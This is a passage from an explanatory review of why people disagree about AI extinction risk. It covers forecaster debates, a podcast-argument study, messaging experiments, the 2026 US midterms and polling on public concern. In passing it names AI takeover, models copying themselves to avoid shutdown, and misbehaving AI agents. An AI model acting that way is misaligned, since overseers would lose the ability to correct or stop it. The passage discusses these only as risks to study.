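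The long-run answers still matter for persuasion. Several sceptics objected to that label. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of most people dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance. An advocate who wants such people to support precautions may not need to change their p(doom). It is harder to convince them that the work is urgent, because someone who expects trouble in the twenty-fifth century can reasonably leave most of it to others.

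### Long chains of reasoning

Rosenberg and colleagues also thought that much of the dispute went beyond AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a cleverer species, arrived.

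The sceptics also said that extinction is unlikely because it would require a long series of specific things to go wrong. The concerned participants made the same argument about survival, which they said would require a long series of things to go right. One of them, under the alias Teshi, called these two ways of thinking "default-success" and "default-failure".

An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose there are four independent safeguards against an AI catastrophe, and everyone agrees that each has an 80% chance of working. If a catastrophe happens only when all four fail, its probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%, which is close to the sceptics' median. If a single failure is enough, the probability is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), or 59%. Two people can therefore agree about every safeguard and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of hundreds.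 In reality, one cause might defeat several safeguards at once, such as an AI clever enough to get round them all. That would raise the first figure and lower the second.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued over whether the concerned group's trust in long arguments was a weakness. One suspected special pleading, unless the group reasons the same way about other subjects. Another thought the difference came from the burden of proof, since sceptics can point out that nothing of the kind has ever happened, while anyone predicting a break with the past needs a theory of why it will come. A third accepted this explanation but said it didn't help the concerned side, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them.

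Some concerned participants would deny that their argument is long. One of them, Wesley, argued roughly that people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to, that they seem to be making progress, and that they don't know how to control what it would want. This argument is short, but it may still rest on many assumptions. A sceptic will ask how likely such a system is to want to kill everyone, and answering that adds more steps. The sceptics' own position also rests on assumptions, such as that people will notice danger in time and respond sensibly.

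### What podcast guests disagree about

The adversarial collaboration involved only 22 people. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for the sources of disagreement in a much larger body of material, 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview programme that has hosted many prominent AI researchers and executives. They used language models to break down what guests said about AI into conclusions and supporting premises, including unstated ones. They sorted the premises into claims about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values.

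On existential risk they found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and used the models to find the underlying points on which each pair clashed. Causes and forecasts together accounted for 66% of these root disagreements, though they made up only 39% of the premises. Present facts made up the same share of the premises but 19% of the root disagreements, and values accounted for 11% of the root disagreements. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

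Koçak and colleagues describe the existential-risk debate as a disagreement over design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as a designed object whose behaviour its makers can anticipate and control, while pessimists see a process that produces abilities and failures nobody foresaw. The pessimists' view is close to the claim that developers grow AI systems without understanding them. LeCun knows how neural networks learn, but he draws different conclusions from the pessimists about how much control people will have over the resulting systems.

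The label is the researchers' own, however, and they matched the two sides' arguments by hand. The optimists' reasons were quite varied. Ten of their chains of reasoning relied on there being no credible route to superintelligence soon, and only six on the idea that a designed system would lack the drives that make evolved creatures dangerous. One interviewer chose the guests, and most of the pairs never debated each other. Human reviewers had no reservations about the premises the models extracted in 196 of the 200 chains they checked.

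Koçak and colleagues think their result agrees with that of the adversarial collaboration because neither points to a clash of moral values. This is encouraging, because evidence can in principle settle disputes about causes and forecasts. But their five categories don't include disagreements about what counts as good evidence, such as how far to trust an argument with many steps. If those disagreements are what divide people, they would be misclassified under this method. The podcast study also didn't involve anyone trying to change a guest's mind.

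### What it means when nobody moves

Sceptics can take the failure to converge as evidence that the argument for concern is weak. One of the forum readers said that if an argument can't persuade clever people with good records of prediction, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. He added that the concerned side has more reason for bias, since people who work on AI safety would be among the most important in history if they were right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. He would have thought differently if the superforecasters had gone up to even 1% or 2%.

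Superforecasters' track records give their forecasts some weight, but those records come from questions about the near future. In one large project, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Nobody knows whether the same skill works for unprecedented events decades away. Forecasters who expect little change will do well on most short-term questions, whether or not that expectation is right for AI catastrophe.

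The sceptics spent far more time on the project than the concerned group, and named specific findings that would multiply their estimates by ten. Concerned people might still call them stubborn, and one sceptic, imagining what the other side would say, referred to his own group's "smug dismissiveness". But the arguments for calm didn't move the concerned group much either, so the same criticism would apply nearly as much to them. Failing to move is also not unusual in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey that asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their adversary had shifted their beliefs. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

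Both groups may also have responded reasonably and still disagree because they started with different probabilities. A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann doesn't rule this out. As *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, the theorem shows that perfectly rational people can't go on disagreeing if they start with the same probabilities and know each other's current estimates and rationality. These two groups plainly didn't start with the same probabilities, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

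Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned person puts it at 25%. Both hear the same new argument and agree that it doubles the odds. The sceptic goes to 0.2% and the concerned person to 40%. Both have reacted correctly and to the same degree, but the gap has grown from about 25 percentage points to about 40. To bring the sceptic up to 25%, the argument would have to multiply the odds by 333. Few arguments are that strong, particularly ones the listener has already heard in some form.

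This explanation fits the evidence best, but it doesn't imply that the starting points are equally good. One group may have chosen a better comparison, though neither side could show which in 80 hours of discussion. The explanation also doesn't show that the case for concern is sound, since a weak argument would have produced the same stalemate.

The result applies most clearly to people like the participants. The institute chose them because they disagreed strongly, and most had already given a numerical estimate of the risk and defended it. Someone who has never considered the question has no estimate to defend and may be much easier to persuade.

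## The view that nearer harms move people more than extinction

Some communicators doubt that persuading newcomers of the extinction risk achieves much, even if it is easy. They think most people who hear that AI might end humanity agree that this sounds bad and then do nothing. They would rather talk about lost jobs or chatbots that harm children, because people might demand that politicians act on those.

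*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view. In various polls, about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. This ranking matters because politicians tend to act on issues that voters rank highly. On other issues organised interests have more say, and the best-organised interest in AI is the technology industry.

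Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction seriously. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they think this makes them unusual. Their dispute with Nate Soares is about tactics.

### Why extinction might leave people cold

They offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, so they cling to their existing worldview and play down or dismiss whatever reminded them. On this account, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches people's attention but then makes them reject the message.

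The second reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI ability doubles every six months. After five years it has doubled ten times and is 1,024 times as large. Someone who expects it to keep growing by the same amount as in the first six months will guess that it is 11 times as large. Stories in which AI goes from useful to unstoppable within a few years depend on exponential growth, so they feel far-fetched to people who picture linear growth.

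The third is that the story contains nothing from the listener's own life. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which they call the self-reference effect. Most people have worried about losing a job, and any parent can imagine a child in trouble. Nobody has lived through a takeover by machines, and most people have seen one only in films such as *The Terminator*.

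All three findings come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate when people hear about AI. They also compared how often people searched Google for "AI extinction" and "AI suicide". Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the one-sentence statement on extinction came out. Searches for "AI suicide" reached a much higher peak in August 2025, after news stories about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at the same time. This evidence fits the first mechanism badly, because a teenager's suicide is also a reminder of death and people didn't look away from it.

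They also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They attribute its effect to viewers having seen pictures of Hiroshima and, in many cases, remembering the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is reasonable, but it relies entirely on the third mechanism. If people can respond to a film about their own deaths as long as they can picture those deaths, then avoidance of death explains little of why extinction moves them less than nearer harms.

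The second mechanism has a different problem. Some people have thought about rapid AI progress and find it unlikely because they expect bottlenecks, as the sceptical forecasters did, and explaining compound growth to them wouldn't help. The third mechanism therefore looks the strongest of the three, and it is also the easiest to test.

### Eighteen messages

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 screens, each with four randomly chosen messages, and picked the strongest and weakest on each screen. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from giving everything a high mark, which is a common problem with ratings. Each person saw each message about three times, and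 the test produced nearly 16,000 screens of choices in total. A message does well if people pick it as the strongest more often than as the weakest.

Messages about jobs came first. Messages about children also did well, and more consistently than any other theme, whatever the wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the weakest, and existential risk had the lowest score. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did best among 18–24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth out of six.

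Wording mattered a lot for at least one theme, mental health. One message lowered its average: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that message, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as strongest and weakest about equally often. With only three messages per theme, some of the gap between themes may come from how well the researchers wrote them. They kept the messages to similar lengths, but they had already concluded from their reading that extinction was a poor theme, and they wrote the extinction messages themselves.

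They are also campaigners. They wrote the paper to answer the question "How do we mobilize the public?", and they identify which groups would be easiest to recruit. They hope to prevent extinction, so they have no obvious reason to want it to move people less, but they do have a reason to present the alternative as a strategy that works. The summary on *From catastrophic to concrete*, a page published by the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank where one of them works, concludes that their strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change". In the full paper's limitations section, they write that the step from public pressure to good regulation "remains contingent".

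"Mobilising" is a strong word for what the study measured, since nobody in the test signed a petition or contacted a politician. The study says in one place that respondents chose the message that would make a person most likely to take such action, and in another that they chose the most compelling message. Even on the first description, the result is respondents' guess about their own future behaviour.

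The test also only compares the messages with each other, so some theme had to come last. One respondent might be ready to sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages and another might never sign anything, but their answers are identical if they rank the messages in the same order. The test therefore can't show whether the jobs messages would move many people to act or hardly anyone.

An average can also hide a committed minority. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 95 might find a message about jobs more compelling than one about extinction but act on neither, while the other five are so alarmed by the extinction message that they write to their representative. The jobs message would win a survey easily, even though only the extinction message led anyone to act. There is no evidence that the public divides this way, but political movements tend to start with small numbers of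 very motivated people, and Trippenbach and colleagues were once such people.

In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat from AI as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. So jobs may be the best subject for getting people's attention but not for getting them to act.

The result is still useful to anyone who has one sentence to interest an average American. It is much less informative about talks and books, which have room to explain how extinction might happen. The threat of losing a job needs no explanation, so it has an advantage in very short messages.

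### Making a distant risk feel close

Campaigners who accept the third mechanism could try to make the risk of extinction feel personal instead of switching to nearer harms. Psychologists call a risk psychologically distant when it seems far away in time or place, would happen to other people, or seems unlikely. Extinction caused by AI is distant for most people in at least two of these ways.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of reducing this distance by having people write a story, with help from AI, about their own lives in some possible future. A participant first fills in a form about their circumstances. One language model writes an opening scene to match, a second predicts how events would affect that person, and a third turns the predictions into a plot. The participant then writes for six or seven minutes. Whenever they pause, a fourth model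 suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

Both experiments were about issues other than AI risk. The first, with 1,007 Americans, was about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupts daily life. Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly assigned people to write a story about the issue, to read a ready-made one, or, as a further control, to use the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

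Writing the personal story made both risks feel closer. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary.

| | Felt closeness | Policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellites, compared with reading a story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
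| Satellites, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.36 means the average person who wrote a story felt closer to the issue than about 64% of those who read one.

Closeness rose by almost the same amount in both experiments, but attitudes to policy changed much more in the one about satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites in the previous two years. In the science experiment, attitudes changed somewhat among people who knew little about the subject and hardly at all among those who knew more. Newcomers' views also changed the most at the Harvard talk.

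It is hard to say which of the two issues AI extinction resembles. AI gets a huge amount of coverage, which suggests that opinions have begun to harden, but little of that coverage is about extinction. Plausibility may be another difficulty. Participants in the satellite experiment complained most often that the story was implausible, and one called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". A story about extinction would presumably attract more of these complaints. It also couldn't describe the extinction itself, because its author would have to be alive to write it.

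Some participants got so involved in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. About 13% of the complaints in the science experiment were of this kind. Making AI risk personal can cause the same problem, because a vivid story about one person's bad year doesn't explain what a government should do.

The experiments support the third mechanism, since they show that making an issue personal can change how people feel about it and sometimes which policies they favour. In the satellite experiment, it also affected whether people intended to vote against politicians who would cut funding for satellite security. But people reported all of this straight after writing, and the researchers didn't check what they did later.

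### Whether the support carries over

Even if the campaigners are right that people act on nearer harms, the resulting laws may not reduce the risk of extinction. A government worried about children could require chatbots to check users' ages, and one worried about jobs could pay for retraining. Neither measure would stop an AI company from training a system that nobody knows how to control, but politicians and voters might think the government had dealt with AI.

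Trippenbach and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They worry that campaigns might go no further than age limits, parental controls or content warnings, which could calm the public without giving governments any real ability to oversee AI. They also worry about a backlash in which the industry dismisses the whole subject as a moral panic.

They answer that campaigners should use nearer harms to argue for general rules. After a chatbot suicide, for instance, a campaigner could call for tests before a model is released, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. All of these would also help against a catastrophe. They compare this with environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy supply.

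A test of whether a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager doesn't show whether a model could copy itself and avoid being switched off. But if a regulator already has the staff and legal power to delay a release over the first test, adding the second is much easier than starting from nothing. Rules made for nearer harms could therefore plausibly help with extinction risk when they apply to the models themselves. Age checks and job retraining are unlikely to help, because they apply only to how people use AI or to what happens to them afterwards.

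Soares's point about credibility also applies to campaigners who win a law by talking about children, since they may later have to admit that they worry more about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend linking the nearer harms to wider regulation from the start. That would reduce the problem, but it isn't the same as telling people about extinction.

Some advocates of the nearer issues wouldn't see any of this as a drawback, because they care about those issues for their own sake. *A Roadmap for Action*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group very critical of the AI industry, also calls for campaigns on issues rooted in people's lives, with the aim of taking power away from the large technology companies. A law that protects workers would be a success for such a campaign even if it did nothing about superintelligence.

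### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

People in this camp often worry that talk of distant dangers distracts from harms AI is causing now, such as biased hiring software, which can look trivial next to extinction. The AI Now Institute (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence has become such an abstract and absolute goal that it "gains default priority" over everything else, and asks whose interests this serves.

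Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were much more concerned about these present harms than about extinction.

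There is little reason to suspect that the researchers wanted this result. When Hoes announced the study, she called extinction "sci-fi doom". The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to that phrase but points out that any bias it reveals would be against this result. The post argues that worries about AI generally add to one another instead of competing.

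The experiments show only that one worry didn't reduce another. Someone who hopes that concern about jobs will grow into concern about extinction needs evidence that the first worry increases the second, and these experiments don't provide it.

The experiments also tested only part of the distraction argument. People can worry about two things at once, but critics who complain of distraction are often thinking of journalists, funders and politicians, whose time and money are limited. A newspaper has one front page, and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. An experiment on what members of the public feel after reading headlines can't show whether a minister who spends a week on superintelligence neglects biased software. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of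 present ones.

In the study, headlines about an AI catastrophe increased concern, which is awkward for Trippenbach and colleagues as well. If people defend themselves against reminders of their own deaths by dismissing them, the headlines should have had no effect or backfired. Even after reading them, though, people remained much more worried about present harms, as the third mechanism would predict.

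### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. This was an imperfect test on real voters, because nobody randomly assigned them to hear about jobs or extinction.

The polls seem to contradict each other about how much AI mattered. Just before the vote, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported a *New York Times*/Siena poll that let people name any issue as the most important one for their vote. Less than 0.5% named AI or data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI models run on. But in an NBC exit poll cited in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most crucial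 issue.

Both results can be true. A voter who cares most about the cost of living, and who blames a new data centre for part of the electricity bill, would name the economy in the first poll and still call data centres a major factor in the second. This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' idea that people see AI as one of a larger set of things making life harder. The exit-poll figure can't be read as a measure of concern about extinction, since it also counts people who just don't want a large building near their home.

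Candidates in the 2026 midterms concentrated on nearer harms. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, on rising utility bills that voters associate with data centres, and on the safety of children who use chatbots. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes a count of more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats aired advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Campaigns pay for research into which messages work, so their choices are some evidence about voters. But campaigns also copy one another and avoid sounding odd, which Soares would say is the habit he is complaining about.

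The clearest action people took was on a local issue, data centres. By Gage's count, 40 of 41 ballot measures on them went against the industry. Votes to restrict or ban something are far stronger evidence of mobilisation than a preference between slogans, and these votes support the general claim that people act on things close to home. However, Trippenbach and colleagues had not included data centres among the six themes they tested a year earlier, so their survey could not have identified the issue that most visibly got people to act.

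It is unclear whether these votes reduce the larger risk. Training the most advanced models takes enormous computing power, so a shortage of data centres might slow AI development. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports a warning from Goldman Sachs that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American capacity. But companies can build in other states or abroad, and towns that ban data centres because of their water use are not objecting to what the computers would be used for.

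Campaign groups that favour AI safety or oppose the industry on populist grounds also spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million by groups that want light regulation. All 11 candidates whom two of the populist groups opposed lost. One party won almost everywhere that year, so it is hard to know how much the spending mattered.

Analysts disagreed about whether AI helped decide the result. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to their use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim, who writes for the AI policy newsletter *Transformer*, thinks AI didn't decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Hashim's view fits the *Times* poll better, though an issue can help a party without being anyone's main reason for supporting it.

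Observers agreed more about what would follow. WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January 2027, with hearings and subpoenas on matters such as how companies test their models before release. Hashim predicted that a bill setting tough safety standards and requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved would pass within a few months, though he was less sure that President Trump would sign it. If the bill becomes law, it will be the best example so far of the carry-over that Trippenbach and colleagues hope for, because candidates who talked about electricity bills and children will have passed a law that also applies to catastrophic risks. The carry-over would be hard to isolate, though, because politicians had other reasons to worry about powerful models by then, including a series of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved.

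Two days later, however, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) wrote in the same newsletter, in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, that the new majority would have to pass AI policies that voters notice in their daily lives to keep their support. Voters would notice a lower electricity bill, but few would notice a rule about testing the most powerful models, so a party that won on the nearer harms may well address those harms first.

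## What the public already believes

Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI could threaten humanity's survival. If they mean it, campaigners only need to get them to act. But respondents may be agreeing with a statement they have hardly thought about, in which case campaigners still have most of the persuading to do.

### The polls of September 2026

Several national polls asked about the danger in September 2026, soon after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported the highest level of concern. When asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 73% of adults were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

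This question is easy to say yes to because "could" and "potentially" both soften it and, like the 2023 statement, it doesn't commit anyone to a probability. People who say yes also may not be thinking of an AI that escapes human control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

In an online poll for *Politico* between 13 and 15 September, the firm Public First asked 2,064 adults how large the risk from AI is. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

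The other two polls used vaguer questions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, which could mean anything from killing a few people to killing everyone. Between 18 and 21 September, *The Economist* and the polling company YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called them very serious. That question didn't single out extinction, so people may have been thinking about jobs.

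### What a middle answer does

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of general attitudes to AI. In Pew's survey, 52% said they were more concerned than excited, 9% said they were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer when it asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 55% said more harm while 34% said more good.

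The negative share is almost the same in both surveys, but the positive share is nearly four times as large in Quinnipiac's. A middle answer may therefore draw mostly on people who would otherwise lean towards optimism, though the two questions differ in other ways too, so this isn't a clean test. In all five surveys, more people were negative than positive. The ratio of negative to positive answers depends heavily on the options offered, and is almost six to one in Pew's survey but less than two to one in Quinnipiac's.

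Support for a pause also seems to depend on the options pollsters offer. In a two-way question, *Politico* found 48% in favour of pausing AI development and 31% in favour of continuing. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September, 47% chose slowing down and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Many of the people who support a "pause" in a two-way question may therefore prefer something milder, which matters to groups such as MIRI that want a halt.

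The questions about human survival had no neutral option, so many people without a firm view probably chose "somewhat concerned" or "moderate risk". Excluding those answers lowers Quinnipiac's figure from 73% to 38% and *Politico*'s from 63% to 37%.

Roser left out polls that use opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, a fifth of young American adults (those under 30) agreed with a statement calling the Holocaust a myth. Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, and only 3% agreed. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, though it weights the answers to match the population. If *Politico*'s online sample had the same weakness, the 17% who chose "almost certain" may include people who clicked carelessly. But opt-in panels can't explain the high overall level of concern, because Quinnipiac calls randomly generated phone numbers and found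 even more concern.

### The change since 2023

For more than three years, YouGov has repeatedly asked people how concerned they are, if at all, that AI will end the human race. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were at least somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% that November, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). It had fallen to 37% by March 2025, but YouGov (2025) found 43% again that June.

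There was no upward trend in the first two years, although chatbots improved enormously and people who feared extinction gave interviews and published open letters. Even the 6-point rise between March and June 2025 may be partly noise. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll had the same, the margin of error on the difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points.

General attitudes to AI worsened more steadily. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. It was 46% when YouGov (2026) asked at the start of April. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) also reports that attitudes cooled in 2026 after improving for two years. The share who think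 AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, according to Semafor.

In September 2026, when warnings of extinction were widely reported, Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life was 53%, slightly lower than in March. People seem to judge AI's effect on their own lives fairly separately from what it might do to humanity. YouGov found a similar separation in April 2026, when 46% expected AI to be bad for society but only 28% expected it to be bad for them.

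### Liberals and conservatives

Since 2023, concern about extinction from AI has risen among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

There used to be hardly any gap between Democrats and Republicans. *Poll* (2023), a news item from the radio station WIOD, reported a YouGov poll of voters in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In March 2026, YouGov asked whether any technology might end the human race, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned.

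The size of the gap between Democrats and Republicans depends on the question. It is 24 points on whether the risks of AI are "very serious", but only 7 points on Pew's question about concern and excitement. In *Politico*'s poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. The two groups were equally likely to think it almost certain.

The split makes it hard to attribute the rise to argument alone. Conservatives could hear the same warnings from the same AI executives, but as a group they became no more worried. People may be taking their opinion from politicians they trust, and President Trump has dismissed the warnings. Some liberals who say they fear extinction may be expressing dislike of Trump or of the technology companies. The warnings may also have reached more liberals because the two groups follow different news. And YouGov questions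 a new sample each time, so the group that calls itself liberal in 2026 differs somewhat from the group that did in 2023.

Advocates have not lost conservatives the way climate campaigners have. When YouGov (2025) asked Americans in August to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans picked climate change. Opinion on AI is far less divided. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans also told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) in February and March that the government had done too little to regulate AI. But if the trend continues, a warning about AI could start to sound like a liberal opinion, and conservatives might reject it without considering the argument.

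### How 59% and 4% can both be right

The results of several 2023 Rethink Priorities surveys about AI risk look contradictory. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and 26% disagreed. But when Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 adults for the single most likely cause of human extinction, about 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

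The table shows these results alongside others from the same year. The figures for concern and for likelihood with no date specified come from YouGov, and the rest come from Rethink Priorities.

| Answer | Share of Americans, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | 59% |
| At least somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| At least somewhat likely that AI will end the human race, at any time | 44% |
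| At least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| At least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| AI is the likeliest cause of extinction | 4% |

One person can consistently give answers that count toward some rows of this table and not others. A woman might put the chance of extinction in the next 50 years at 5% from nuclear war and 3% from AI. A 3% chance that everyone dies is terrible, so she is concerned and agrees with the statement. But she calls extinction from AI only slightly likely and names nuclear war as the most likely cause. If every American thought as she does, the first two rows would be 100% and the last three would be 0%.

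Rethink Priorities points out that people who say they are "concerned" in answer to these questions might be describing how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. To separate these, the researchers asked how much people worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI, and 72% said they worried a little or not at all.

Estimates of a risk's probability depend on the period they cover. YouGov set no time limit, so respondents could have had any period in mind. Estimates also vary widely between people. An earlier American survey, described by Rethink Priorities (2024), asked for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. Neither figure describes a typical American, because many people dismiss the risk while half put it at about 15% or more.

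A ranking shows how AI compares with other threats, but not how large people think any of them is. It also depends on how many threats people can choose. In the August 2025 survey that let people choose three, 16% included AI. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick it (18% to 12%), even though Democrats are more likely to be concerned about AI. This may be because Democrats used one of their choices on climate change.

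Few voters rank AI among their top political issues, where it competes with the cost of living as well as with other risks such as asteroids. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction likely and didn't put AI in their top two.

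That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and gave AI a high priority. They make up only about a third of the 6% who gave AI a high priority, so most of that 6% seem to have had other reasons, as campaigners who focus on nearer harms would predict. It would be harsh to say that the other voters who expected extinction don't care. They might sensibly vote on issues such as rent because they expect extinction in 300 years or believe that no politician can prevent it.

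### Why some people disagree with the 2023 statement

Rethink Priorities also asked a new sample of 1,101 people to explain their answers to the statement. It sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories, and an explanation could fall into more than one.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
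| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% |

Many of the people who gave the most common reason were objecting to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others brought up climate change. This objection was much more common among people younger than the median age (43%) than among older people (28%). People who object to the comparison don't necessarily think AI is safe, and some might support strict rules for it. The comparison was meant to show serious concern about AI, but it may have put off a few people who would have accepted the rest of the statement.

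People who thought AI wasn't a threat yet often took this as reason enough to ignore it for now. One complained that Siri couldn't even take down a text message reliably. Rethink Priorities suggests that advocates explain why preparation has to start early. This is the objection that AI progress since 2023 is most likely to have weakened, because it depends on what the systems can do.

Fewer people reject the risk outright than the overall level of disagreement suggests. If 26% of the public disagrees with the statement and 23.4% of those people say AI won't cause extinction, that is only about 6% of the public. About 2% think AI must stay under human control. Some of them wrote that programmers decide everything an AI does, which is a mistake about how developers make these systems. These are rough estimates, because the sample was small and the researchers didn't weight it to match the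 population. The researchers also warn that people may not know their real reasons and may make up a plausible one when asked.

### Britain

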